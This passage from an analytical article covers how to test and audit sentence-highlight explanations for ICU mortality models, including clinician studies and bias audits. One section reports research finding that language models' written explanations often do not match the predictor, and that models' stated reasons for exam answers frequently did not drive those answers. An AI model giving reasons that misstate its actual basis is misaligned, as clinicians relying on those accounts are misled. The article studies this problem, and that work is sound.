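A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The first explanation is occlusion, so its scores are the effects of altering one input at a time. Its infidelity is exactly zero because the test in this example repeats that calculation.

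The choice of test can also reverse which method scores better. In the five-sentence record, when sentences are deleted one at a time, occlusion has an error of 0 and Shapley values have an average squared error of 0.4 in log-odds. When B and C are deleted together, the Shapley values correctly predict a drop of 2.0, while occlusion predicts no drop. If a paper's preferred method wins on a single criterion, the reason may be only that the method and the criterion share a formula.

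Shanklin and colleagues examine eight criteria and conclude that most of the disagreement isn't measurement error. "Accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement until somebody says what the explanation claims. I find this persuasive, and it gives an auditor a usable rule, which is to match the test to the words on the screen:

- "The model relies on this statement" calls for comprehensiveness, with every copy removed.
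- "These sentences are enough to explain the estimate" calls for sufficiency.
- "This sentence is worth 0.8 in log-odds" calls for a comparison of predicted and observed changes, using the kinds of deletion that the reader will have in mind.

A case study on the reasons that American lenders must give for refusing credit shows how a short list can omit important factors. Suppose two factors raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present, while two others add 3 and 2.5 independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the other two factors, even though correcting either member of the pair would remove the full 4. A mortality display that shows only the top three sentences could likewise leave out the most consequential pair in the record. Interaction scores for the pairs most likely to interact would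 identify such a pair.

Sun similarly argues, from work on language models, that no single metric suits every task and use. Some choices are still worse than others, and choosing the criterion after seeing the results is hard to defend under any account of faithfulness.

### When a language model describes the scores

Some systems pass the scores to a language model that writes a short paragraph for the clinician. The paragraph needs its own test because it can be wrong even when the scores are right.

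Kamalov also tested this step in a study of dementia prognosis. Using data from 307 people with complete test results, Kamalov hid every combination of four expensive tests, asked the model to predict and explain, and then restored the hidden results to see what difference they made. Four language models wrote 51,200 narratives in all. With no special instructions, the open-weight models mentioned that a test was missing in only 48% of the cases where they should have. Listing the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%.

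Claims about whether an extra test would change the prediction were right 27% to 41% of the time. A loop that checked each claim against the prognostic model raised that to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. The loop did not improve claims about how important an observed result was and whether it had raised or lowered the risk. For the open-weight models, 86% to 88% of those claims matched the scores however the prompt was written.

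The inputs were scans and test results, so the percentages may not hold for notes, but the design is easy to apply to them. An auditor can hide a note category from patients who have it, explain the prediction, then restore the notes and compare. For sentence scores, the most important claim to check is direction, meaning whether a sentence raised or lowered the predicted risk. If about one claim in eight is wrong, a paragraph with eight claims will contain about one error on average, and a busy reader may not question an error such as "the stable blood pressure raised the risk."

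### A minimum set of tests

The tests should run on patients the model wasn't trained on, with results for deaths and survivors reported separately. If comprehensiveness has a standard deviation of 0.2 across patients, averaging over 100 patients gives a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to distinguish a useful ranking from a random one. With three list lengths and ten random draws for each, the deletion tests take 67 model runs per patient, or 6,700 for 100 patients.

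| Test | Report | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency at each list length, in probability and log-odds, with copies removed singly and together, beside random sentences of matching length | If the top sentences do no better than random ones, don't display the list |
| Replacement | The same figures with ordinary sentences substituted for the removed ones | If the leading statements change, the model may be reacting to missing text |
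| Planted sentences | Known and recovered effects for one plant, two copies and one unread sentence; then for a plant in the training data | An error on the exact rule means a fault in the code or a method unsuited to copies |
| Random weights | Rank correlation between scores from the trained and the randomised model | A high correlation means the scores describe the text more than the model |
| Training seeds | Rank correlation across at least five models, and how often the same statement comes first | Limit conclusions to the model in use and repeat the tests after retraining |
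| Rewording | Changes in risk and in score for about 50 sentences that a clinician has checked | If the risk changes, report a fault in the model; if only the scores do, repeat the deletion test |
| Attention, if displayed | AUROC, AUPRC and calibration with equal weights, and rank correlation with occlusion | If equal weights do as well, remove the attention display |
| Written summaries, if used | Share of claims that match the scores, with direction counted separately | Show the scores and the original sentences instead |

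## Checking what clinicians learn from highlighted sentences

Sentence scores can pass every faithfulness test and still mislead clinicians. A doctor might treat the highlighted sentences as a summary of the patient, or trust a bad estimate because a quotation from the notes appears beside it. Testing whether this happens requires studies with clinicians, which measure four different things.

| Measure | What the clinicians do | What a good result shows |
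|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Rate the highlighted sentences, or mark the important ones themselves | The highlights match clinical opinion |
| Prediction | Forecast the outcome from the highlights alone | The highlights contain information about the patient |
| Preference | Rank several kinds of explanation | People like the format |
| Effect on decisions | Decide with and without the explanation | The explanation changes what people do |

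None of these tests measures faithfulness. A program could highlight the grimmest sentences in the record whenever the mortality model predicts death, without ever examining how the model works. Doctors would agree with its choices, could forecast death from them, and might prefer them to those of a real attribution method. They might even make better decisions. But the highlights would not explain why the model predicted death.

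### Forecasting death from the top-ranked sentences

Feng and colleagues (2020) tested sentence highlights for ICU mortality predictions. For each patient, they selected the sentences with the highest attention weights in their hierarchical classifier. Each selected sentence had to have an above-average weight, and they selected no more than a tenth of the record's sentences, up to a maximum of 20.

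An expert physician saw these sentences one at a time, without the rest of the record. After each one, the physician either predicted the outcome or asked for the next sentence.

| | Patients who died | Patients who survived | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119 | 136 | 255 |
| Physician made a forecast | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Forecast was correct | 69.2% | 96.3% | 82.7% |
| Sentences read before a correct forecast | 4.0 | 3.5 | |
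| Sentences read before a wrong forecast | 4.2 | 8.2 | |

Four sentences were about 0.5% of a typical record, so 82.7% is impressive. But the percentages correspond to 36 patients who died after the physician forecast survival, and only 5 who survived after a forecast of death. The physician forecast survival for about 165 of 251 patients, although only 134 survived. A doctor who leans towards survival when unsure will be right about most survivors whatever the highlights contain, so that habit may explain part of the 96.3% accuracy on survivors.

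Feng's team suggest the same bias, and add that interpreting a sentence about a dying patient depends more on context. Their evaluator commented that a seemingly poor condition can lead to opposite outcomes depending on the patient's other conditions. The team therefore recommend highlighting sentences within the full notes instead of showing them alone.

They also point out that correct forecasts took fewer sentences, and take this as a sign that the ranking is generally reliable. The difference is large only for survivors, where it depends on five wrong forecasts. For patients who died, the physician stopped after about four sentences whether the forecast was right or wrong, so the physician evidently often thought the first few sentences were enough when they weren't.

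The most serious limit is that the team tested only cases the model had predicted correctly. In those cases the model's prediction matches the patient's outcome, so the test can't show whether physicians learned about the patient or about the model. The model was wrong about roughly one patient in five on its full test set. If it wrongly predicts death for a survivor and the highlights lead the physician to forecast death too, the highlights have conveyed the model's prediction but made the physician's judgement worse.

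The sample was also balanced between patients who died and patients who survived. About 81 of the physician's 86 forecasts of death (94%) were right. In an ICU where 10% of patients die, the same error rates would give 69 correct forecasts of death and 33 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only about two thirds would be right. Even this estimate assumes the physician would do as well on the cases the model gets wrong.

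Finally, the physician never judged randomly chosen sentences for comparison, so we don't know how much the attention ranking contributed. We also don't know how much the physician lost by not seeing the rest of the record, because the physician never judged complete notes.

### Rating sentences as helpful

In a second test, a physician saw the model's prediction and all the selected sentences for 128 other patients. This test also included only correct predictions. The physician rated 72.2% of all the sentences, and 80% of the first four for each patient, as helpful for understanding the prediction.

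| | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 76 | 52 |
| Sentences | 958 | 486 |
| Rated helpful, all sentences | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| Rated helpful, first four | 75.9% | 86.4% |

The 72.2% is the average of the two groups' percentages. Counting every sentence equally gives about 69%, because the patients who died had more sentences. Assuming every case had at least four sentences, only about 55% of the later sentences for the patients who died were helpful. A display for high-risk patients should probably show fewer than the 20 sentences Feng's team allowed, and the team reaches a similar conclusion.

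The physician rated a sentence "helpful" if it was a good clinical reason for the model's prediction, so the ratings measured plausibility. A sentence about multiple organ failure was helpful if the model predicted death, and one about stable laboratory results was helpful if the model predicted survival. A sentence that the model relied on for a bad reason would count as unhelpful, even though an auditor needs to see it.

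The result also depends heavily on how "helpful" is defined. In the mortality task, a sentence with no bearing on the outcome counted as unhelpful. In the team's separate sepsis task, an irrelevant sentence counted as helpful if the model predicted no sepsis, a standard by which almost any highlighting method would do well. For those patients, 95.0% of the sentences counted as helpful.

As a further check, the team trained a small attention model to predict ratings of a beer's appearance from written reviews. About 76% of the words with the most attention fell within passages that people had marked as relevant. This figure again measures agreement with people and doesn't show whether the words affected the prediction.

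### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses, to compare four explanations of a model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. One explanation highlighted words chosen by LIME, another highlighted words chosen by attention, a third showed a similar patient, and the fourth was a short rationale written by GPT-4. Fifteen clinicians preferred the GPT-4 rationale, 12 preferred LIME, and none ranked attention first.

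The gap between first and second place is too small to mean much. If the 27 people who chose one of those two had no preference between them, a gap of three or more would occur about 70% of the time. The result for attention is much firmer, because none of the 32 people put it first, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 10,000 if all four formats were equally popular. But the attention display highlighted words, and highlighting whole sentences might have done better.

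The written rationales have a more basic problem, which is that GPT-4 wrote them without access to the mortality model's calculations. It received the note, the outcome the model had predicted, and six worked examples labelled with their true outcomes. If the model had predicted death because of a template heading, GPT-4 could still have written a sensible paragraph about kidney failure. The clinicians' preference is therefore evidence about how to present an explanation, but not about why the model made its prediction.

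### Clinicians' highlights as training data

If clinicians' reasons differ from the model's, one response is to train the model on the clinicians' reasons. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried this on a large scale outside the ICU in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*. The task was to use a pathology report to identify where a cancer started. Specialists had highlighted the text that justified their answer, producing 99,125 rationales averaging about 14 words.

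Adding 96,679 of these rationales to the training set raised the basic model's accuracy from 0.885 to 0.888, while adding the same number of complete labelled reports raised it to 0.903. A team with a fixed annotation budget would therefore gain more accuracy by labelling more patients. The choice is even easier for ICU mortality, because the hospital already records who died.

In a second comparison, a model trained only on the highlighted text reached an accuracy of 0.801. One trained on the reports with that text removed reached 0.881, almost as high as with the full reports. The specialists' reasons were sensible, but the model could do without them because the remaining text evidently contained most of the same information. Clinical notes are at least as repetitive, and a mortality model may also rely on text that no doctor would highlight.

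Adding rationales to the full reports made the model's attention overlap more with the specialists' highlights. This could make a display easier to accept, but agreement with clinicians becomes a weaker test. If a model was trained to attend to what clinicians mark, its agreement with them mostly shows that the training worked.

### Written reasons that may not drive the answer

In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how far a language model's explanation can differ from the predictor's behaviour. Their predictor used vital signs, laboratory results and similar data from the first 24 hours. They gave the patient's data and the predicted risk to a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which wrote an explanation. They then compared the factors named in the explanation with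 the three inputs that had the largest Shapley values.

Overlap is the number of factors the two lists share divided by the number of different factors across both. Two lists of three that share one factor score 1/5, or 0.2. The average was 0.171, and half of the explanations shared nothing with the predictor's top three inputs. Splitting the work into four steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines, lowered the overlap to 0.077 but raised the score for guideline use from 0.143 to 0.762 and the score for plausibility slightly, from 0.671 to 0.700.

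This comparison used only 14 cases and automated scoring instead of clinicians, so the exact figures are unreliable. The cause is clearer. The language model never received the Shapley values, so it had no direct information about what the predictor had used. In Kamalov's dementia study, the language models did receive the attribution scores, and most of their statements about importance and direction matched those scores.

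Even when the language model makes the prediction itself, its stated reasons need testing. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 medical exam questions and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They deleted these concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%).

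Bolla and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Another possible explanation, which is less worrying, is that exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so deleting one may change nothing even if the model used them all. Occlusion has the same problem with copied statements. Random variation could also produce some of the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Answers that varied more when the team repeated the same question were also more likely to change after a deletion, and some would have changed anyway. Repeating the questions with nothing deleted would show how many answers change by chance.

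The low percentage still matters because a reader who sees five reasons will probably assume that the answer depended on each of them, and in most cases it didn't.

### What happens to decisions

Designers often justify explanations as a way to help clinicians reject bad advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a large randomised test of this idea in *JAMA*. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians saw predictions from reasonably accurate models and from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

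Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on. For a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap could have spotted the problem.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of the heatmaps ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The heatmaps may have helped modestly, but they clearly didn't restore accuracy to its level without AI.

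A highlighted sentence is easier to read than a patch of bone on an X-ray, but two experiments from 2026 give little support for the idea that text works better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested advice with and without written explanations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* is closer to sentence highlighting because it showed doctors the sources behind an AI's answer. In it, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, view the AI's answer and its citations, judge whether the citations supported it, and then answer again.

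| Study | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan: without and with heatmaps | Accuracy rose by 2.9 and 4.4 points | Accuracy fell by 11.3 and 9.1 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*: without and with written explanations | 69.9% and 74.6% followed the advice | 40.0% and 37.7% overrode the advice |
| Chanda and colleagues: doctors who saw no support in the citations, and doctors who saw some | 34.0% and 76.9% corrected their own wrong answer | 92.0% and 34.8% kept their own right answer |

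An explanation that helps people tell good advice from bad should make them more likely both to accept correct advice and to override incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice, while overriding of incorrect advice fell by a small amount that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants distinguish correct from incorrect advice.

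The contrast in the dermatology study is much larger, and overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But nobody randomised whether a citation seemed supportive, so a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 25 and 23 decisions. The association is strong, and it is worrying for sentence highlights because they are also real text shown beside an answer that may be wrong.

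Three reports on intensive care doctors suggest that explanations often have little effect. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 of these doctors to choose doses of fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. An AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour. The shift was essentially the same, 85 ml an hour, when the recommendation came with a list of the most important inputs. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

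The group then ran a study in a simulated ICU with a mannequin, a nurse and an AI screen. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) found that they looked more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but didn't look back at the patient's chart more often. It found no clear increase in attention to the explanations, though that comparison had too few doctors to rule one out.

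The doctors probably recognised the unsafe advice from their own knowledge, since the researchers had made the doses extreme. Most ICU doctors know that a huge dose of norepinephrine is dangerous for a patient with high blood pressure, but it is harder to recognise that a mortality estimate of 67% should be 30%. Explanations may therefore matter more for mortality predictions, both in helping doctors and in giving them false confidence.

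Some evidence is more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, includes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a radiology study in which explanations of the individual image improved accuracy more than comparisons with typical examples. However, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. That review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

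Researchers also disagree about whether experience protects clinicians from being misled. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites dermatology experiments in which experienced doctors resisted incorrect advice better than lay people did. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), however, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time on average, and the more experienced ones did so more often. This sample is too small to settle the question, but a hospital shouldn't assume senior staff will catch the AI's errors.

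On balance, the evidence doesn't support presenting explanations as a safeguard against a faulty model. None of these experiments tested sentence highlights for ICU mortality predictions, so the effect of such highlights on decisions is still unknown.

### A study that could show benefit or harm

A useful study has to include cases where the model is at fault, but these are hard to identify from mortality alone. A patient with a 70% predicted risk of death may survive even if the estimate was right. The study therefore needs some faults that researchers can confirm without relying on the outcome. For example, a model might raise the risk because of the phrase "comfort measures only" in a note, even though a later note cancels that plan.

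Several recent papers describe methods worth borrowing. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three ICU clinicians predict mortality in 72 cases, sampled both by outcome and by whether the AI had been right. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) similarly recommends examining true alarms, false alarms, true reassurances and false reassurances separately. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) replaced real explanations with shuffled ones in ten cases without telling the clinicians.

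*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) shows why the study must observe actual decisions. Five experts scored every possible treatment for six difficult cases before the researchers recruited 228 critical care physicians. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have done so only 31.8% of the time. They often improved on poor advice. Measuring only the quality of the advice would have misrepresented its effect on decisions, and ratings of highlighted sentences could mislead in the same way.

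For sentence highlights, the study could run as follows.

1. **Choose the cases.** Each clinician reviews 15 past patients. Five have a confirmed model fault. The other ten include deaths and survivors with both high and low estimates.
2. **Get an unaided answer.** The clinician reads the full notes, estimates the risk of death and chooses what to do next, such as continuing the plan or asking a senior colleague to review the patient.
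3. **Randomise the display.** One group of clinicians sees only the model's estimate. Another also sees highlights that have passed the faithfulness tests. A third sees randomly chosen sentences in the same format, matched for length and note category.
4. **Ask again.** The clinician gives a new estimate and a new decision, then predicts what the model's estimate would be without the top statement. The researchers can check this last answer by running the model.
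5. **Score the answers.** A panel rates the possible decisions before the study starts. The researchers report faulty and sound estimates separately, and weight any overall result to match how often each occurs in practice.

Suppose a survivor's notes record that a plan for comfort measures only was cancelled, and a faulty model gives a 67% risk of death. A doctor who first estimated 20% might move to 45% after seeing the model's figure alone. Adding a faithful highlight could then make the doctor's estimate better or worse. If the doctor follows the highlight, finds the cancellation and lowers the estimate to 25%, the squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.06. If the doctor instead takes the words "comfort measures only" as support for the prediction and says 60%, the error rises to 0.36.

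If random sentences work as well as the real highlights, the benefit comes from having any text on the screen. If the real highlights make clinicians more likely to accept both sound and faulty estimates, they aren't helping clinicians tell the two apart. Average accuracy could still improve. If clinicians accept 5 more of every 100 sound estimates and 10 more of every 100 faulty ones, they make fewer errors overall only when more than two thirds of the estimates are sound. The highlights could therefore become harmful if the model's performance declined after a change in the hospital's patients or notes.

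The main outcome should be how often clinicians reject faulty estimates. Detecting an increase from 40% to 50%, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, takes about 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² = 384 decisions per group. More are needed because answers from the same clinician tend to be similar. If those answers have a correlation of 0.1 and each clinician sees five faulty cases, the requirement rises by a factor of 1.4 to about 538 decisions per group. That means 108 clinicians per group, or 324 across three groups, which is more than Sivaraman and colleagues recruited but fewer than the 457 in the Michigan experiment.

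## Auditing the model across many patients

A bedside clinician sees one patient's highlights at a time, so they are unlikely to notice a pattern in a fault that affects one estimate in twenty. An auditor can collect the highlights of hundreds of patients and look for the same questionable reason recurring. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, count even a correct output as an error if the algorithm reached it in a clearly flawed way, because the same flaw is likely to produce wrong outputs later. Accuracy figures can't reveal the flaws behind correct outputs. Sentence scores can suggest where to look for them, but the same paper warns that explanation tools alone are weak evidence of risk.

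### Two suspicions that need a test

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2020), in *ISeeU2*, trained a convolutional network on nursing notes from the first 48 hours of 16,970 MIMIC-III stays, reaching an AUROC of 0.863. They estimated a Shapley value for each word with DeepLIFT, a fast method that compares the network's output with its output for a reference input, here the average word vector. The network takes exactly 500 words, so the software fills shorter records with blanks, and DeepLIFT scored most of those blanks as evidence of survival. Patients who died had longer notes (a median of 1,135 words, against 934 for survivors), so the researchers suspected that the network was using note length.

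They present this as a strength of deep learning, but for a hospital it is closer to a hazard. A wordier nursing template could raise the mortality estimates of patients with short notes even if the patients themselves had not changed.

The scores don't show whether the suspicion is right. The software drops common words and keeps at most 500 of the rest, which probably removes much of the difference between a 934-word record and a 1,135-word one before it reaches the network. *ISeeU2* doesn't report either of the two tests that would settle the question. The first is to fill the blanks with neutral sentences from other patients' notes and check whether the predicted risk rises. The second is to cut every record to the same length, retrain the network and check whether AUROC falls.

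Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez also explained some odd highlights, such as the abbreviation "pt" for patient, as statistical flukes. In an audit, an odd highlight from a faithful method is worth investigating, but it has to be read in context. For example, "melena", black stool caused by bleeding, seemed to favour survival until they read the full phrase and saw that the patient had none.

*Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* raises a similar question. Its model gave high attention weights to sentences that mention height and weight, which the paper takes as a sign that the model captures diverse signals. Body weight could well matter, since patients with advanced cancer often lose weight. But staff may also record height and weight at particular kinds of visit, such as when they calculate a drug dose, in which case the sentence indicates the kind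 of visit. Changing "80 kg" to "50 kg" would distinguish the two explanations. If that leaves the estimate the same but deleting the sentence changes it, the model is using the fact that somebody weighed the patient.

Neither of the paper's own checks settles this. One compared the model's attention with that of a copy trained on shuffled outcomes and found an average similarity of 0.578. Attention weights are never negative, so this measure can't fall below 0, and the figure means little without the similarity between two copies trained on the real outcomes. The other was a survey of four experts about four patients' reports, which found 67.2% agreement. That equals 43 of the 64 available points, so the average answer apparently fell between "neutral" and "agree".

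### The audit procedure

1. **State the question and what would count as a fault.** "Are the model's reasons sensible?" is too vague to test. "Would more than 10% of high-risk patients fall below the alarm threshold without their treatment-limitation orders?" has an answer.
2. **Draw the sample at random within groups.** A reasonable start is 200 patients above the alarm threshold, 100 who died despite a low estimate and 100 low-risk survivors. The first group will contain false alarms as well as deaths. Results from the three groups need separate reporting, or weighting by how common each group is.
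3. **Find the top statement in each record.** Group copies first, so that repetition doesn't push a statement down the list. For low-risk patients, also take the statement that lowers the risk most. Add one random sentence from each record for comparison.
4. **Have two reviewers code the sentences separately.** They should see the surrounding note but not the risk estimate, the outcome or which sentences are the random ones.
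5. **Measure their agreement**, then let a third person settle the differences.
6. **Test each suspected fault** by changing the text and by retraining.

Suppose an audit of an invented model gives these results for the 200 high-risk patients:

| Code | Example | Top statements |
|---|---|---|
| Physiology | "Pupils fixed" | 70 |
| Treatment-limitation order | "Comfort measures only" | 46 |
| Diagnosis | "Septic shock" | 30 |
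| Treatment | "On two vasopressors" | 30 |
| Administrative text | "Transferred from outside hospital" | 14 |
| Template | "Plan of care reviewed" | 10 |

The reviewers gave the same code to 170 of the 200 statements, or 85%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both reviewers used each code about as often as the table shows, chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares, or 0.23. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23) = 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa usually means the codes need clearer definitions. For example, "intubated, family considering comfort care" fits two codes, so the reviewers need a rule for it.

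Treatment-limitation orders rank highest in 46 of 200 cases (23%, 95% interval 18% to 29%). If only 4% of the randomly sampled sentences are orders, they rank highest far more often than expected from their share of the text.

### Deciding whether the model depends on the orders

The 23% figure depends only on whether an order ranks first, not on how much it adds to the log-odds. The top sentence may add only 0.2 in a record with hundreds of weak sentences, while an order that ranks second in another record may add 2.0 and not be counted. The follow-up test therefore includes every sampled high-risk patient with an order in the notes, whatever its rank. Suppose there are 80 such patients.

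The auditor removes all text about limits on treatment from these 80 records, including copies and paraphrases, and reruns the model. As a control, the auditor then restores that text and removes the same amount of other text from the same note categories.

| Falls below the alarm threshold | Patients |
|---|---|
| Only when the orders are missing | 36 |
| Only when the other text is missing | 1 |
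| In both cases | 2 |
| In neither case | 41 |

The difference is 35 patients, or 17.5% of the 200 (95% interval 12% to 23%). The whole interval is above the 10% threshold set in advance, so the model depends on the orders enough to fail the criterion. If the counts had been 4 and 3, the auditor would have reported that orders often top the list but rarely affect whether a patient triggers an alarm.

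This test settles the question for the model in use. To find out whether a replacement model needs the orders, the auditor trains about five models with the orders and five without. Training several of each keeps ordinary variation between runs from being mistaken for an effect of the orders.

| Effect of removing the orders from the text | Effect of retraining without them | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
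| Large | Performance holds | The model uses the orders, but other text can replace them; check whether that text merely hints at the same decisions |
| Large | Performance falls | The orders carry information that the rest of the notes lack; whether to keep them depends on the model's purpose |
| Small | Performance holds | No sign of dependence; look for missed paraphrases before closing the question |
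| Small | Performance falls | Unexpected; check the editing code and the variation between runs |

Liu, Glocker and colleagues describe a model for detecting a collapsed lung that had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on X-rays showing a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best where a doctor had already made the diagnosis. An auditor of a mortality model can likewise measure its AUROC among patients who have no treatment-limitation order. Some drop is normal even for a sound model, because the remaining patients are more alike, so the fair comparison is with the retrained model's AUROC on the same patients.

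### When the audit finds nothing

If reviewers find no instance of a particular fault in 100 random cases, its true rate could still be about 3%. At a true rate of p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.03. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 cases.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the fault whenever it occurs, but some faults are almost impossible to recognise by reading. If reviewers notice the fault only half the time, the limit for 100 clean cases doubles to about 6%.

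### Comparing groups of patients

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes and trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or White. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.78 at a New York hospital. Also removing the 25 most predictive words for each group lowered the MIMIC-III AUROC only to 0.73.

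Some of the predictive words reflect differences in disease, such as "sickle" for sickle cell anaemia. Others are harder to justify, such as "reddened" and "bruising", which predicted that a patient was White, possibly because staff miss these signs on darker skin. Among married women, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients.

The team also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten redacted notes. They were right 54% of the time and barely agreed with one another (multi-rater kappa of 0.05). Adam and colleagues conclude that people reviewing highlighted words may not notice that the words convey race. The experiment is a weak comparison of people and models, because the team chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would also have scored about 50%.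 But the conclusion about reviewers still holds, and adding a seventh code for "stands in for race" wouldn't fix the problem.

Comparing average scores between groups is more informative, provided the auditor separates how often a kind of sentence appears from how much it counts when it does. Suppose sentences about agitation contribute an average of 0.24 to the log-odds in one group and 0.12 in another. There are two simple ways to get this result:

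| | Group 1 | Group 2 | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with such a sentence | 30% | 15% | What staff write, or how often patients are agitated |
| Average score when present | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Share of patients with such a sentence | 30% | 30% | |
| Average score when present | 0.8 | 0.4 | How the model treats the sentence in context |

In the second case, the auditor should swap the words that identify the group and run the model again. For sex, that means changing pronouns and words such as "husband". For language, the auditor can change "Russian-speaking" to "English-speaking". "Russian" was among the words most predictive of White patients at both hospitals in Adam's study. The auditor should also run the model with a control edit of the same length.

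Equal scores across groups don't show that a model is fair, because only written text gets a score. Suppose patients with pressure damage to the skin have a 30% risk of death and similar patients without it have a 10% risk. Staff record the damage in 80 of 100 White patients who have it and in 40 of 100 Black patients who have it. The model gives a 30% risk to patients whose notes contain the sentence and 10% to the rest, so the sentence scores 1.35 in log-odds in both groups. Thirty patients in each group die, but the model's estimates add up to 26 deaths among the White patients and 18 among the Black patients.

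Only outcomes can reveal that gap. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) recommends reporting calibration, differences in false-negative rates, net benefit at the decision threshold and the clinical consequences of errors for each group. Estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 100 deaths in a group and a false-negative rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. At the usual significance level, about one in 20 comparisons between groups that don't differ will also show a difference by chance, so any difference needs to be confirmed in new patients. The groups that matter may not be in the demographic table, and *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (2024) addresses how to find groups that nobody defined in advance.

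### Stigmatising language

Notes can also contain judgements about patients. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, studied words such as "noncompliant", "combative" and "abuser" in a MIMIC-III mortality model. At least one word on their list appeared in 24.2% of notes about Black patients and 22.4% of notes about White patients.

The best-known example is a note about a man who fell at home and later died. The model estimated his risk of death at 48%. Without the word "combative" in the note, the estimate rose to 60%, above the 50% threshold. Adding "Pt is an African American" to the original note lowered the estimate to 32%, while adding "Pt is a Caucasian" left it at 48%. With "combative" masked, the estimates for these two versions were 64% and 61%, so the racial gap seemed to depend on the stigmatising word.

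The team then added sentences to every record in the test set and measured recall for deaths.

| Added statement | Recall for deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Caucasian | 46.0% |
| African American | 40.6% |
| History of drug abuse | 42.7% |
| Caucasian with a history of drug abuse | 41.4% |
| African American with a history of drug abuse | 36.6% |

The effect of race is clear and is a serious finding. But the gap between the two races is 5.3 points without the drug-abuse phrase and 4.8 points with it, so the phrase didn't widen the gap. The interaction suggested by the single note doesn't appear in the full test set, which is a good reason to treat a striking case as a lead to check across many patients.

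Deleting the listed words from the test notes that contained them raised recall for deaths from 57.3% to 58.3%. Deleting the same number of random words gave a recall of 57.2%, averaged over 100 draws. This comparison makes the small effect credible. However, the list includes "compliance", "compliant" and "narcotics". In an ICU, "compliance" often describes how easily the lungs stretch, so some of the deleted text probably described physiology.

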